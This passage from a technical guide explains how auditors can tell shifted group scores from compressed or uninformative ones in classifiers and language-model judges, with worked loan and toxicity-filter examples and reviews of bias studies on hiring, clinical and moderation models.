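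| | Group A | Group B, compressed | Group B, flat | Group B, random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread ratio | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fullest band 0.1 wide | 25% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Slope on evidence | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | about 0 |
| AUC within the group | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | about 0.5 |

### Squeezed but ordered, or no information at all

The AUC distinguishes the compressed model from the flat model, though their scores look almost the same in a plot. The compressed model's scores contain as much information about group B as about group A, but group B's scores span only a tenth of the scale. A bank that only wanted to rank group B's members against each other could use these scores as they are, but the flat model's scores would not help.

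Scores squeezed close together can easily lose their order. If the compressed model rounded its scores to one decimal place, 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53 would all become 0.5, making the model identical to the flat model. Group A's scores would not change.

Noise has a similar effect. Suppose each score also varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.05. Two people in group A whose true probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6 would still be ranked correctly 99.8% of the time, but two people in group B with the same true probabilities would be ranked correctly only 61% of the time. The AUC would stay at 0.75 in group A and fall to 0.60 in group B.

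Auditors should therefore collect the most detailed scores the model can give. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models that evaluate job candidates, found that fine-grained scores reflected changes in a candidate's qualifications more reliably than yes-or-no decisions or a few ordered categories did. When two people receive the same coarse rating, an auditor can't tell whether the model is unable to distinguish them or the rating scale has hidden the difference.

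### The harm changes direction with the threshold

Unequal treatment usually hurts the same group wherever the user sets the threshold. Stereotypical judgement can help a group or hurt it, as the bank's thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6 showed, and much smaller changes around 0.5 are enough to switch between the two:

| Threshold | Group A accepted | Group B accepted, compressed | Group B accepted, flat |
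|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.55 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

With a cutoff of 0.45, the compressed model approves loans for 200 people in group B whose true probabilities of repaying are 0.2 or 0.4, while people in group A with the same probabilities get no loans. About 140 of those 200 will default. With a cutoff of 0.55, it rejects 200 people in group B whose true probabilities are 0.6 or 0.8, and about 140 of them would have repaid.

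A group whose scores are close together does well when the threshold is below those scores and badly when it is above them. A lender that approves most applicants and a scholarship program that accepts very few could therefore find opposite disparities with the same classifier. The consequences are reversed for a toxicity classifier, where a high score is the harmful one. If comments about one group all score close to 0.5, a low threshold removes every harmless comment, and a high threshold leaves all the abuse online.

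The auditor should plot each group's acceptance rate against the threshold. The line drops steeply for a group whose scores are bunched together. For the compressed model, group B's line falls from 100% to 0% between 0.47 and 0.53, so a small change in the bank's policy, made for reasons unrelated to group B, can change the decision for everyone in the group.

### How much spread there should be

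A spread ratio of 0.1 is alarming only if the group's scores should vary about as much as the comparison group's. Members of one real group may be more alike than members of another.

Matched versions of the same cases solve this problem. *mFARM* (Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues, 2025) used them to audit four open language models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on hospital records. The models predicted whether emergency patients needed immediate intervention and whether inpatients should get opioids. Each patient's record had 13 versions, one with no mention of race or gender and twelve with different combinations of the two. Since every version covers the same patients, the spread of predicted probabilities across patients should also be the same.

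With full records, all four models scored a perfect 1.00 for equal variance on both tasks. When the records contained only the patient's age and main complaint, BioLlama scored 0.358, while the other three models scored between 0.83 and 0.97.

The score is 1 minus an average effect size. For two groups whose variances have the ratio R, the effect size is |R − 1|/(R + 1), or zero if Levene's test finds no significant difference. BioLlama's average effect of 0.642 corresponds to a variance ratio of 4.6, or one standard deviation about 2.1 times the other, which is a substantial difference for records that describe the same patients.

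But the effect size doesn't distinguish too little spread from too much. A model that spread group B's scores ten times too widely would have the same R (0.01) and effect size (0.98) as the compressed model. Adappanavar and colleagues were mainly concerned about too much spread. In their illustration, four clinically identical patients in one group get probabilities between 0.68 and 0.72, while four more in another group get 0.95, 0.45, 0.90 and 0.50. An auditor would need the standard deviations themselves to detect stereotypical judgement.

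A model can also pass a test for equal variance by giving everyone nearly the same score. Before further training, the models in this audit often gave a single answer, such as "yes", to nearly every patient. BioLlama got 1.00 for equal variance even though it was right in 49% of emergency cases, in a set where half the patients needed intervention. Treating all patients alike isn't a *group* bias, but readers could easily take a perfect score to mean that the model judges patients individually. Reporting the slope or AUC in each group would show that it doesn't.

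The ordinary Levene's test assumes that each group contains different people. When the same patients appear in every version, the test overstates the uncertainty and can miss small differences. It's better to compare each patient's distance from the median in one version with that patient's distance in another.

If matched versions aren't available, trusted labels can show that the spread of scores is too small. Suppose group B's true probabilities were 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53. The compressed model's scores would then be exactly right, but their AUC would be only 0.525, because repayers and defaulters would have almost the same probabilities. In the running example the AUC is 0.75, which is too high for true probabilities that close together, so the true probabilities must differ more than the scores do.

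This reasoning doesn't work for the flat model, because correct scores would also have an AUC of 0.5 if everyone in group B had the same prospects. To call the flat scores stereotypical, the auditor needs evidence from outside the model, such as payment records, that predicts who will repay.

### Do qualifications count equally in a hiring model?

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) measured the slopes for a real model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already in use on the platform they studied. They work at Malt, a freelance marketplace. The researchers created 10,800 profiles of software developers that varied in skill, experience, pay, reputation and other attributes, with first names that suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. They paired every profile with 16 project descriptions and had the model rate the chance of hiring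 on a 10-point scale, three times for each of the 172,800 pairs.

Every name appeared with every combination of qualifications, so the groups were equally qualified and equally varied. On average, the name made almost no difference to the score. Female names added 0.002 points and Arabic names 0.001, and neither effect was statistically significant.

The slopes did differ slightly. Too little experience lowered candidates' scores by 2.25 points, the largest penalty of all, but the penalty was 0.071 points smaller for candidates with Arabic names than for European men. Experience therefore carried about 97% of its usual weight for candidates with Arabic names, whereas evidence carries 10% of its usual weight in the compressed model.

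An Arabic name lowered a perfectly matched candidate's score by 0.026 points but raised the score of a candidate who lacked only experience by 0.045. The compressed model also marked down the strongest candidates and marked up weaker ones, but the effects here are tiny. Mismatched skills and working arrangements also lowered scores less for candidates with Arabic names. However, having no completed projects and no badge lowered their scores by 0.068 points more than it did for European men. For women, the penalty was smaller for lacking experience and larger for a mismatched industry background. These results show no general tendency to ignore the differences between members of one group.

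Hoffmann and colleagues' numbers fit poorly with their conclusion that the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so the difference in the experience penalty is about a twentieth of a standard deviation. A formula that gives each attribute the same weight in every group explains 90% of the variation in scores. With 172,800 pairs, very small differences can be statistically significant without mattering much to any candidate.

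The results cover one model, and mostly one occupation in one country. When Hoffmann and colleagues had the model rank profiles against each other instead of scoring them one at a time, demographic characteristics counted for more. The method is more valuable than the result, because it can detect when a group's qualifications count for less even if the group's average score is right.

### Small groups

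Estimates of spread from small groups are unreliable. For normally distributed scores, the standard error of a standard deviation is about SD/√(2n), where n is the number of people. That is 22% of the standard deviation with 10 people, 10% with 50 and 3.5% with 400. For two groups of n people each, the relative standard error of their spread ratio is about 1/√n. An auditor therefore needs around 100 people per group to tell a ratio of 0.8 from 1, but only 10 per group to tell 0.1 from 1.

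Classifier scores are often far from normally distributed, and a few extreme values can make the ratio much less certain than the formula indicates. Bootstrapping doesn't assume normality. The auditor draws people at random from each group's sample, with replacement, recomputes the ratio, and repeats this a few thousand times to see how much it varies. The result is still unreliable when the sample is very small, because resampling can't add the kinds of people the sample lacks.

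A precise estimate of the AUC requires many people with each outcome. With 20 repayers and 20 defaulters, an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.08, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 0.9. If only 2 of the 40 people had defaulted, the estimate would depend almost entirely on where those two ranked.

As with gaps in level, an interval is more informative than a non-significant test result. If the interval for the spread ratio runs from 0.4 to 1.6, the audit has shown very little, even though *mFARM* gives the highest score when a difference isn't significant.

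### Differences between people and differences between runs

Scores should vary between people who differ in merit, but one person's score should stay the same across runs and prompt wordings. An auditor who confuses these two kinds of variation could mistake an erratic language model for one that scores people on their individual merits.

Noise can also hide bunching. If every score in the running example varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.05, the total standard deviation is 0.229 in group A and 0.055 in group B under the compressed model. This raises the spread ratio from 0.10 to 0.24. To remove the noise, the auditor can score everyone twice and calculate the covariance between the first and second scores. The noise in one run is unrelated to the noise in the other, so the covariance estimates the variance between people. Here it is 0.05 for group A and 0.0005 for group B.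 The square root of their ratio is 0.10, the correct spread ratio.

Noise was not a serious problem in the hiring study, where only 2.48% of the pairs got different scores across the three runs.

In *Bias and Volatility*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied how language models link occupations with gender. They inserted occupations into sentence templates from Wikipedia and recorded the probability p that a model gave to male rather than female words. An unbiased model would give 0.5. Their stereotype value, p/0.5 − 1, is positive if the model leans towards men and negative if it leans towards women. The paper's distinction between bias and volatility is different from the one between level and spread, although the two sound similar.

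The total risk is the average size of this value across sentences, ignoring its sign. The bias risk is the size of the average value, and the volatility risk is the total risk minus the bias risk. If a model gives "male" a probability of 0.9 for architects in every sentence, the stereotype value is always 0.8, so the total risk is 0.8 and all of it is bias risk. If the probability is 0.9 in half the sentences and 0.1 in the other half, the values of 0.8 and −0.8 average to zero, so the entire risk of 0.8 is volatility risk.

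But if the probability alternates between 0.7 and 0.9, the values are 0.4 and 0.8. The total risk and the bias risk are both 0.6, so the volatility risk is zero despite the variation. With two genders, this measure detects only switches from one side to the other.

Liu and colleagues tested 12 models, most of them now old, such as GPT-2 and Llama 2. Bias risk ranged from 0.25 to 0.87, while volatility risk never exceeded 0.08. Llama 2's chat versions, which were further trained on human feedback, had less bias risk but more volatility risk than the base versions. These numbers don't measure whether a model scores the members of a group alike, because the variation is across sentences, not people. A model with low volatility rarely switches its preference from one group to another, but its scores for people within a group could still vary by any amount.

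The study of résumé summaries by Nghiem and colleagues uses the term "within-group" in a way that could cause the same confusion. Each group is one résumé under eight names, so the ratings within it should not vary at all. They had two language models rate each applicant's fit for a job from 1 to 10. When GPT-4o-mini read the résumé itself, the eight ratings differed by 2 points or more in 5.4% of cases. This rose to 14.0% when it read only another model's one-sentence evaluation of the applicant. For Gemma, it rose from 8.1% to 20.6%.

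With the single sentence, no group did consistently better or worse in GPT-4o-mini's ratings, a pattern that Nghiem and colleagues call "symmetric instability".

But most of the instability wasn't specific to names. Nghiem and colleagues looked at cases where a new name caused an unusually large change in the tone of the evaluation. In 72% to 88% of them, running the model again with the *same* name also caused an unusually large change. If the two were unrelated, the figure would have been about 20%. Some résumés produce unstable evaluations even when the name stays the same, and an auditor can find most of them by rerunning the model, without knowing the applicants' groups.

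Reruns are also needed to interpret a large gap between two individual scores. *Can AI Judge You?* found no overall effect of names on scores, but one model gave a résumé for a senior legal job 78 points under the name Sneha Yadav and 55 under Sneha Jha, surnames that signal different social categories in India. A 23-point gap would matter a great deal to an applicant, but only scoring the résumé repeatedly under each name could show whether the surname caused it.

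### Uniform descriptions in generated text

Much of the research on models that treat a group as uniform is about the text they write, not the scores they give. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) had ChatGPT write 52,000 short texts about American men and women of four ethnicities. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the texts about each group were. Texts about African Americans were more similar to one another than texts about White Americans were, by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Between women and men, it was only 0.037.

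These results held under six other measures of similarity, but all of them relied on language models to represent the texts. *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) raises the concern that such models may introduce their own biases. The paper's title also suggests that the effect may be fragile.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares answers from 3,200 people in 16 identity groups with answers from four models asked to respond as members of those groups. The models' answers were less diverse than the human ones for nearly every group and measure. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five possible positions. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, didn't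 solve the problem, because GPT-4's answers became incoherent before they matched human diversity of meaning.

This flattening affected dominant and marginalized groups alike, so it isn't a group bias in itself. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), however, found that when models described themselves as nonbinary, Middle Eastern or Hispanic people, the descriptions were less varied than for other groups. Descriptions of men were among the most varied.

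A spread ratio can be used here too. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated survey answers with those of real people in the World Values Survey. The standard deviation of the simulated answers was on average only 24% of the real one with one method and 23% with another. On the question of homosexuality in Singapore, the figures were 70% and 66%, so the loss of spread depends heavily on the topic.

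None of this shows that a classifier would give members of the same groups similar scores. A model that invents a person from a group label has no evidence about an individual beyond that label, and a classifier given only the label would be right to give everyone the group average.

Simulated "twins" of particular people are a closer comparison, because the model receives information about the individual. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which the twins' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of 164 measures. The correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's was at most about 0.2, so the twins' answers also contained little information about who would give which answer. However, a model that predicts a person's survey answers badly could still be good at judging whether that person will repay a loan, because the tasks are different.

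## Telling the two apart when both are present

Suppose a text filter gives harmless comments a toxicity score of 0.1 and toxic comments 0.9, except when they mention a particular group. Comments that mention this group score 0.93 if harmless and 0.95 if toxic. These scores are far too high overall, and they hardly depend on what the comment says.

Correcting the level alone would not repair this filter. If half of all comments are toxic, subtracting 0.44 from every score in the group would bring its average to 0.50, the same as everyone else's. But harmless comments would then score 0.49 and toxic ones 0.51, so their scores would still barely differ. An auditor therefore needs to measure each fault separately.

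### Splitting a distance into level, spread and shape

The squared Wasserstein-2 distance provides these numbers without any labels. For two groups of equal size, the auditor pairs the sorted scores as for the Wasserstein-1 distance, but squares the differences before averaging them. The result always splits into three parts:

W₂² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)² + 2σ₁σ₂(1 − ρ)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the groups' mean scores, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between the paired scores (formally, between the two quantile functions, which give the score at each rank in the group). The three terms measure the differences in level, spread and shape.

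The split follows because the average of a squared difference equals the square of the average difference plus the variance of the difference. The average difference is μ₁ − μ₂, and the variance is σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂, which rearranges into the spread and shape terms. *Taylor Diagram and Wasserstein Distance for Model Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to Irpino and Romano, and *Basic statistics for distributional symbolic variables* (2011) includes a proof.

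| Group A compared with group B under: | Level | Spread | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted model | 0.0225 | 0 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Compressed model | 0 | 0.0405 | 0 | 0.0405 |
| Shifted and compressed model | 0.0225 | 0.0405 | 0 | 0.0630 |
| Flat model | 0 | 0.0500 | 0 | 0.0500 |

The model that is both shifted and compressed has the same level term as the shifted model and the same spread term as the compressed model. For the text filter, the level term is 0.44² = 0.194 and the spread term is 0.39² = 0.152, so both faults are large. The square root of each term is in score units, which are easier to interpret.

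Wasserstein-1 separates the two less well. *The Wasserstein Distance for Mortality Comparisons* (2026) describes Resin and colleagues' method for splitting it into shift and dispersion. The method matches low ranks with high ones, such as the lowest quarter of the group with the highest, and counts a shift only where the scores at both ranks differ in the same direction. In the running example, it correctly gives the shifted model a shift of 0.15 and the compressed model a dispersion of 0.18. But it gives the model that is both shifted and compressed a shift of only 0.03 and a dispersion of 0.18, so it misses most of the level error.

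The shape term is zero throughout the table because group B's scores are always a moved or squeezed copy of group A's, or a single point. The term matters when the distributions are less regular. In the earlier example where 380 members of group B score 0.5, 10 score 0 and 10 score 1, the spread term is 0.0125 and the shape term is 0.0350. The shape term therefore makes up nearly three-quarters of the distance, although the main fault is that 95% of the group has the same score. An auditor who finds a large shape term should plot the scores before drawing any conclusion about spread.

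Squaring in the formula removes the sign, so the auditor should report the means and standard deviations along with the terms. The formula also compares only the two distributions, so all three terms would be zero for the model that scores group B at random.

Schefzik, Flesch and Goncalves (2021), in *Fast identification of differential distributions in single-cell RNA-sequencing data with waddR*, used this split to build a statistical test of whether a gene's activity differs between samples in mean, variance or shape. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, apply the split to fairness. They add the variance of the groups' mean scores to the variance of the groups' standard deviations, which works for any number of groups. For two groups of equal size, each part is a quarter of the matching term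 above. Their formula has no shape term because they assume that the input data follow a bell curve in every group. It also counts every difference between groups as unfair, including real ones.

### Quantile–quantile plots

A quantile–quantile plot shows the same three components. The auditor pairs the sorted scores as before and plots each pair as a point, with group A's score on the horizontal axis and group B's on the vertical axis. If the two distributions are identical, all the points lie on the diagonal.

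Under the shifted model, the points lie on a line parallel to the diagonal and 0.15 below it. Under the compressed model, they lie on a line with a slope of 0.1 that crosses the diagonal at 0.5. The line for the shifted and compressed model has the same slope but is 0.15 lower, so it crosses the diagonal at about 0.33. On this line, group B's weakest applicants are above the diagonal, so they score higher than group A's weakest applicants even though the model lowers group B's scores on average.

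The auditor should read the level from the line's height at group A's average score, not from where the line meets the vertical axis. The compressed model's line meets the axis at 0.45, but at group A's average of 0.5 its height is also 0.5, so there is no error of level. A bend in the line indicates a difference in shape. *Basic statistics for distributional symbolic variables* explains ρ as the correlation of the points in this plot, which equals 1 only if they form a straight line.

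Like the formula, the plot pairs people by rank and not by merit, so it can't reveal random scores either.

### Comparing scores within each true class

The comparison within each true class, which corrects for different base rates, can also show whether scores follow merit. (Fairness researchers call equal average scores within each class balance for the positive and the negative class.)

| | Average among repayers | Average among defaulters | Gap from group A, repayers | Gap from group A, defaulters |
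|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.60 | 0.40 | | |
| Group B, shifted | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Group B, compressed | 0.51 | 0.49 | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| Group B, shifted and compressed | 0.36 | 0.34 | −0.24 | −0.06 |
| Group B, flat | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.10 | +0.10 |

The shifted model scores both good and bad risks too low, so both gaps are in the same direction. The compressed model scores good risks too low but bad risks too high, so its gaps are in opposite directions.

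When both faults are present, the direction of the gaps alone can mislead. The shifted and compressed model has two downward gaps, as a model with only unequal treatment would, but their different sizes show that its scores are also compressed. The average of the two gaps, −0.15, is the error of level. The distance between repayers and defaulters is 0.02 in group B and 0.20 in group A, so group B's scores separate the two classes only a tenth as well. The text filter has the same pattern in the other direction, with gaps of +0.83 for harmless comments and +0.05 for toxic ones.

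This test also detects random scores, since repayers and defaulters would then both average 0.50. But it doesn't distinguish random scores from the flat model, so the auditor also needs to check the spread of the scores.

When the outcome is partly luck, two downward gaps don't prove unequal treatment, since the correctly scored third group from earlier has them too. Opposite gaps don't prove stereotypical judgement either, since correct scores would give gaps of −0.10 and +0.10 if a group's true probabilities were 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53. The test is most reliable on simple sentences that are clearly toxic or clearly harmless.

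### Compression at the end of the scale

A model can squeeze a group's scores together by pushing them towards 0 or 1. Another filter also gives most harmless comments 0.1 and most toxic ones 0.9, but it adds 5 to the log-odds of the score whenever a comment mentions the group. Harmless comments about the group then score 0.943 and toxic ones 0.9993. The scores for comments about the group have a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for other comments, so the Wasserstein-2 formula gives a large spread term. However, the filter's only error is adding the same amount to the log-odds for every comment about the group.

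Converting the scores to log-odds shows that only the original filter has lost most of its response to content, though the two filters look almost the same on the probability scale. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 are 4.39 apart in log-odds, and so are the other filter's 0.943 and 0.9993. The original filter's 0.93 and 0.95 are only 0.36 apart, about 8% of what the gap should be.

An auditor who finds high scores with a narrow spread should repeat the measurement in log-odds. If the spread is no longer narrow, it was narrow before because the scores were close to the top of the scale. If the spread is still narrow, the model responds less to the content.

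Some moderation models make the conversion to log-odds easy. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) explains how ShieldGemma, a Google model that checks text against a written policy, computes its probability from raw scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". When the probability covers only these two answers, the difference between their raw scores is the log-odds, so the auditor can avoid rounding errors near 1. If a commercial service returns only a probability, the precision of the log-odds depends on how many decimal places the service gives.

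Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, found signs of this effect in five commercial moderation services. They replaced words for dominant groups with words for marginalized ones and measured the change in score. The changes were mostly larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones. The researchers suggest that when the rest of a sentence already produces a high score, the group word can't raise it much further. For example, Amazon Comprehend scored harmless sentences clearly higher when they mentioned Muslims or Jews, but it did not do this for hateful sentences. A service that responded less to content when those words were present would produce the same pattern, so a comparison in log-odds would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

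### Five metrics for toxicity classifiers

The best-known set of tests for score distributions comes from Borkan and colleagues, who designed it for toxicity classifiers. They compare comments that mention a group with all other comments, which they call the background. Three of their five metrics are versions of the AUC, and the other two compare comments with the same label:

- **Subgroup AUC** is the AUC within the group.
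- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) is the probability that a toxic background comment scores above a harmless comment about the group. A low value warns of false alarms.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) is the probability that a toxic comment about the group scores above a harmless background comment. A low value warns of missed toxicity.
- **The positive average equality gap** is 0.5 minus the probability that a toxic background comment scores above a toxic comment about the group. It runs from −0.5, when the group's comments always score lower, to 0.5, when they always score higher.
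- **The negative average equality gap** is the same calculation for harmless comments.

In the running example, repayers are the positive cases and group A is the background:

| | No bias | Shifted | Compressed | Shifted and compressed | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
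| Positive equality gap | 0 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Negative equality gap | 0 | −0.15 | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.20 |

The shift moves the BPSN and BNSP AUCs in opposite directions, while compression lowers both a little. The two equality gaps have the same sign under the shift and opposite signs under compression. When both faults are present, the gaps have the same sign but very different sizes, as in the comparison of averages. Only the subgroup AUC distinguishes the compressed model from the flat one.

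Borkan and colleagues tried the metrics on seven simulated distributions, labelled A to G:

| Distribution of the group's scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN / BNSP AUC | Positive / negative gap | Closest bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: slightly too high | 1.0 | 0.99 / 1.0 | 0.42 / 0.42 | Unequal treatment |
| B: much too high | 1.0 | 0.76 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | Unequal treatment |
| C: as B, with more positive cases | 1.0 | 0.76 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | Unequal treatment |
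| D: much too low | 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.77 | −0.5 / −0.5 | Unequal treatment |
| E: classes poorly separated | 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.99 | −0.48 / 0.48 | Stereotypical judgement |
| F: too wide, classes still apart | 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | −0.02 / 0.02 | Neither |
| G: too wide, classes overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.03 / −0.03 | Neither |

B and C have the same values because the metrics don't depend on how many comments are toxic. This is useful for real data, where the share of toxic comments varies a lot between groups. E is closest to stereotypical judgement, since toxic comments about the group score too low and harmless ones too high. Unlike the compressed model, E also puts some comments in the wrong order.

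F is the most instructive case, because none of the five metrics shows a problem. All five depend only on which of two comments scores higher, and widening or narrowing the scores evenly around the same centre leaves those comparisons balanced. Suppose a filter gives harmless background comments 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on how close they come to being offensive, and toxic ones 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on severity. It gives the matching comments about a group 0.19, 0.20 or 0.21 if they are harmless and 0.79, 0.80 or 0.81 if they are toxic. All three AUCs are 1 and both equality gaps are 0, although the spread of the group's scores within each class is a tenth of what it should be.

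A moderation filter with a threshold of 0.75 therefore removes two-thirds of toxic background comments but all toxic comments about the group. At 0.85, it removes a third of toxic background comments and no toxic comments about the group. Borkan and colleagues prove that an equality gap of 0 guarantees equal detection rates at some threshold between 0 and 1, but the rates may be equal only at that threshold. They also advise anyone who considers distributions like F a problem to use more sensitive metrics. The spread ratio within each class would be sensitive enough.

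### What the metrics found in Perspective

Borkan and colleagues used the metrics to compare two versions of Perspective's toxicity classifier, the early TOXICITY@1 and the later TOXICITY@6. Between the two versions, the developers had tried to reduce the classifier's bias by adding harmless comments about certain groups to the training data.

False alarms on the template sentences became much rarer. The BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual", from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.67 to 0.98 for "lesbian". But the negative equality gap for "gay" fell only from 0.48 to 0.47, so harmless sentences with that word still scored higher than almost all other harmless sentences. The gap for "bisexual" grew from 0.35 to 0.41. The later version reduced the shift enough to put most toxic sentences above harmless ones, but didn't remove it.

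The nearly perfect order within each group did not carry over to real comments. Borkan and colleagues collected 1.8 million real comments and had people label 450,000 of them by the groups mentioned. Among short comments about gay and lesbian people, the early version's scores for harmless and toxic comments overlapped almost entirely, and both overlapped with its scores for toxic comments in the background. This closely resembles the filter at the start of this section. The later version gave the harmless comments lower scores.

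The improvement was mostly limited to short comments, which the developers had targeted. Across comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less. Results did not improve for groups, such as Black and Asian people, for which the developers had added no harmless comments. An audit that used only templates would have missed the loss of separation in the early version and overestimated the progress in the later one.

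### Older studies of errors and sentiment

Two other studies of earlier classifiers are often relevant to this question, but neither fully separates the two biases.

In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) took a classifier built on the 2018 language model BERT and trained it 100 times on random samples of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. The false-positive ratio averaged 0.58 across the words for different groups. It was 0.03 for "Buddhist" and 1.00 for "bisexual", meaning the classifier marked every harmless post containing "bisexual" as hateful. The false-negative ratio averaged 0.12 and was highest for "homosexual", at 0.49.

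The extreme figures call for caution because some words were very rare. "Non-binary" appeared in only 13 of the 553,300 predictions, while "White" appeared in 16,155. The paper also defines the ratios as shares of *all* posts that mention a word, but interprets the false-positive ratio as a share of the harmless posts that mention it.

Groups that are portrayed as cold or incompetent in everyday language had more errors of both kinds. A pure upward shift in scores would cause more false alarms but fewer misses. The increase in both suggests that the classifier was worse at telling hateful posts about these groups from harmless ones, which is closer to stereotypical judgement. However, if the ratios are shares of all posts, a group that attracts more hate can have more misses for that reason alone. The study also counted decisions, not scores, so it can't show how much each fault contributed.

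Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, examined whether a toxicity classifier still responds to a sentence's meaning when the sentence names a group. The classifier's developers had already trained it to reduce bias. Using sentences like "They are terrible", the researchers calculated how often shifting the model's internal representation of other texts slightly towards that meaning raised their toxicity scores. This happened for 87% of texts when the adjective was very negative and for none when it was neutral or positive.

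This changed when they replaced "They" with the name of a group. For gay people, Black people and Muslims, the score usually rose even with positive adjectives, so "Black people are wonderful" made a text look more toxic. For disabled people, the score did not rise even with very negative adjectives. For women, negative adjectives raised the score and positive ones didn't, as expected.

Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the group's name outweighs the sentiment. This result could come from a pure shift rather than stereotypical judgement, because their measure counts how often the score rises, not by how much. Suppose the name of a group adds 3 to the log-odds, a negative adjective adds 1 and a positive one subtracts 1. Together, the name and adjective raise the score by 4 if the adjective is negative and by 2 if it is positive. The measure gives the maximum in both cases, even though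 the classifier responds to the adjective just as strongly as it would without the name. The size of each rise would show whether the result came from a pure shift.

### Current moderation models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that some recent models raise fewer false alarms just because a text names a group, but that some of these models now miss hate against women that they would catch if it targeted another group.

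In the commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues tested in 2024, replacing a word for a dominant group with "gay" still raised the score by 0.24 on average. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased of the five, and words for Latino people usually *lowered* scores slightly. In the most extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 machine-generated texts about Jewish people. Only half of the texts were toxic, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. These decisions show that the scores were too high, but not whether, above the threshold, toxic texts still scored higher than harmless ones.

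Smaller language models can make the same mistake. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models used as moderators, includes a harmless sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B flagged it, while Gemma 2 9B did not. This is only one sentence, and all three models date from 2024 or earlier.

The best evidence on newer models comes from Wang and Song (2026), *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. In September 2026 they tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences. They used 421 templates, each with seven versions that differ only in the group they name. For each template, they took the error on a given group's version, subtracted the error rate on the other six, and then averaged the differences.

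All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) between 95% and 97%. The apparent differences between groups in the full test set came mostly from reclaimed slurs, which the set includes for only some groups. These differences largely disappeared on harmless templates. But Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 points for GLM, while MiniMax missed only two such sentences.

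The models' explanations suggest how this happens. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women, its explanation described the sentence as personal dislike or as not targeting a group, but cited the group's protected status for another version of the same sentence. Wang and Song don't assume that such explanations reveal the model's reasoning. Adding a definition of hate speech that explicitly includes sex did not close the gap, and it led one model to miss more hate against immigrants, whom the definition didn't mention.

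This looks like unequal treatment, with scores for women too low, but the gap appears only among hateful sentences. A downward shift in scores for women could produce this pattern if harmless sentences already score close to 0, because the shift couldn't lower them much. A weaker response to hateful content about women would also produce it. We can't distinguish these explanations from the published error rates, but we could with reliable scores converted to log-odds.

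*Rating the Raters* (2026) works in log-odds. It estimates how much more or less readily each language model rates a comment as hateful when the comment targets a particular group. For some groups, all the models had a lower threshold for rating a comment as hateful. The method fits one adjustment for each combination of model and group, which makes it a good measure of unequal treatment. But it has no term for how strongly a model responds to differences between comments about the same group, so it can't measure stereotypical judgement.

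*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) measures how well eight language models separated hateful from harmless comments about each target group, and reports the average AUC. It was highest for comments about LGBTQ+ people, at 0.69, and lowest for comments about women, at 0.57, and Black people, at 0.58. The models could barely tell hateful comments about women from harmless ones. Part of the weakness may come from combining results from 30 versions of the prompt, since shifts in the overall level of scores between prompts can change how comments rank. The higher AUC for LGBTQ+ people doesn't rule out false alarms on harmless comments about them, as the early Perspective classifier showed.

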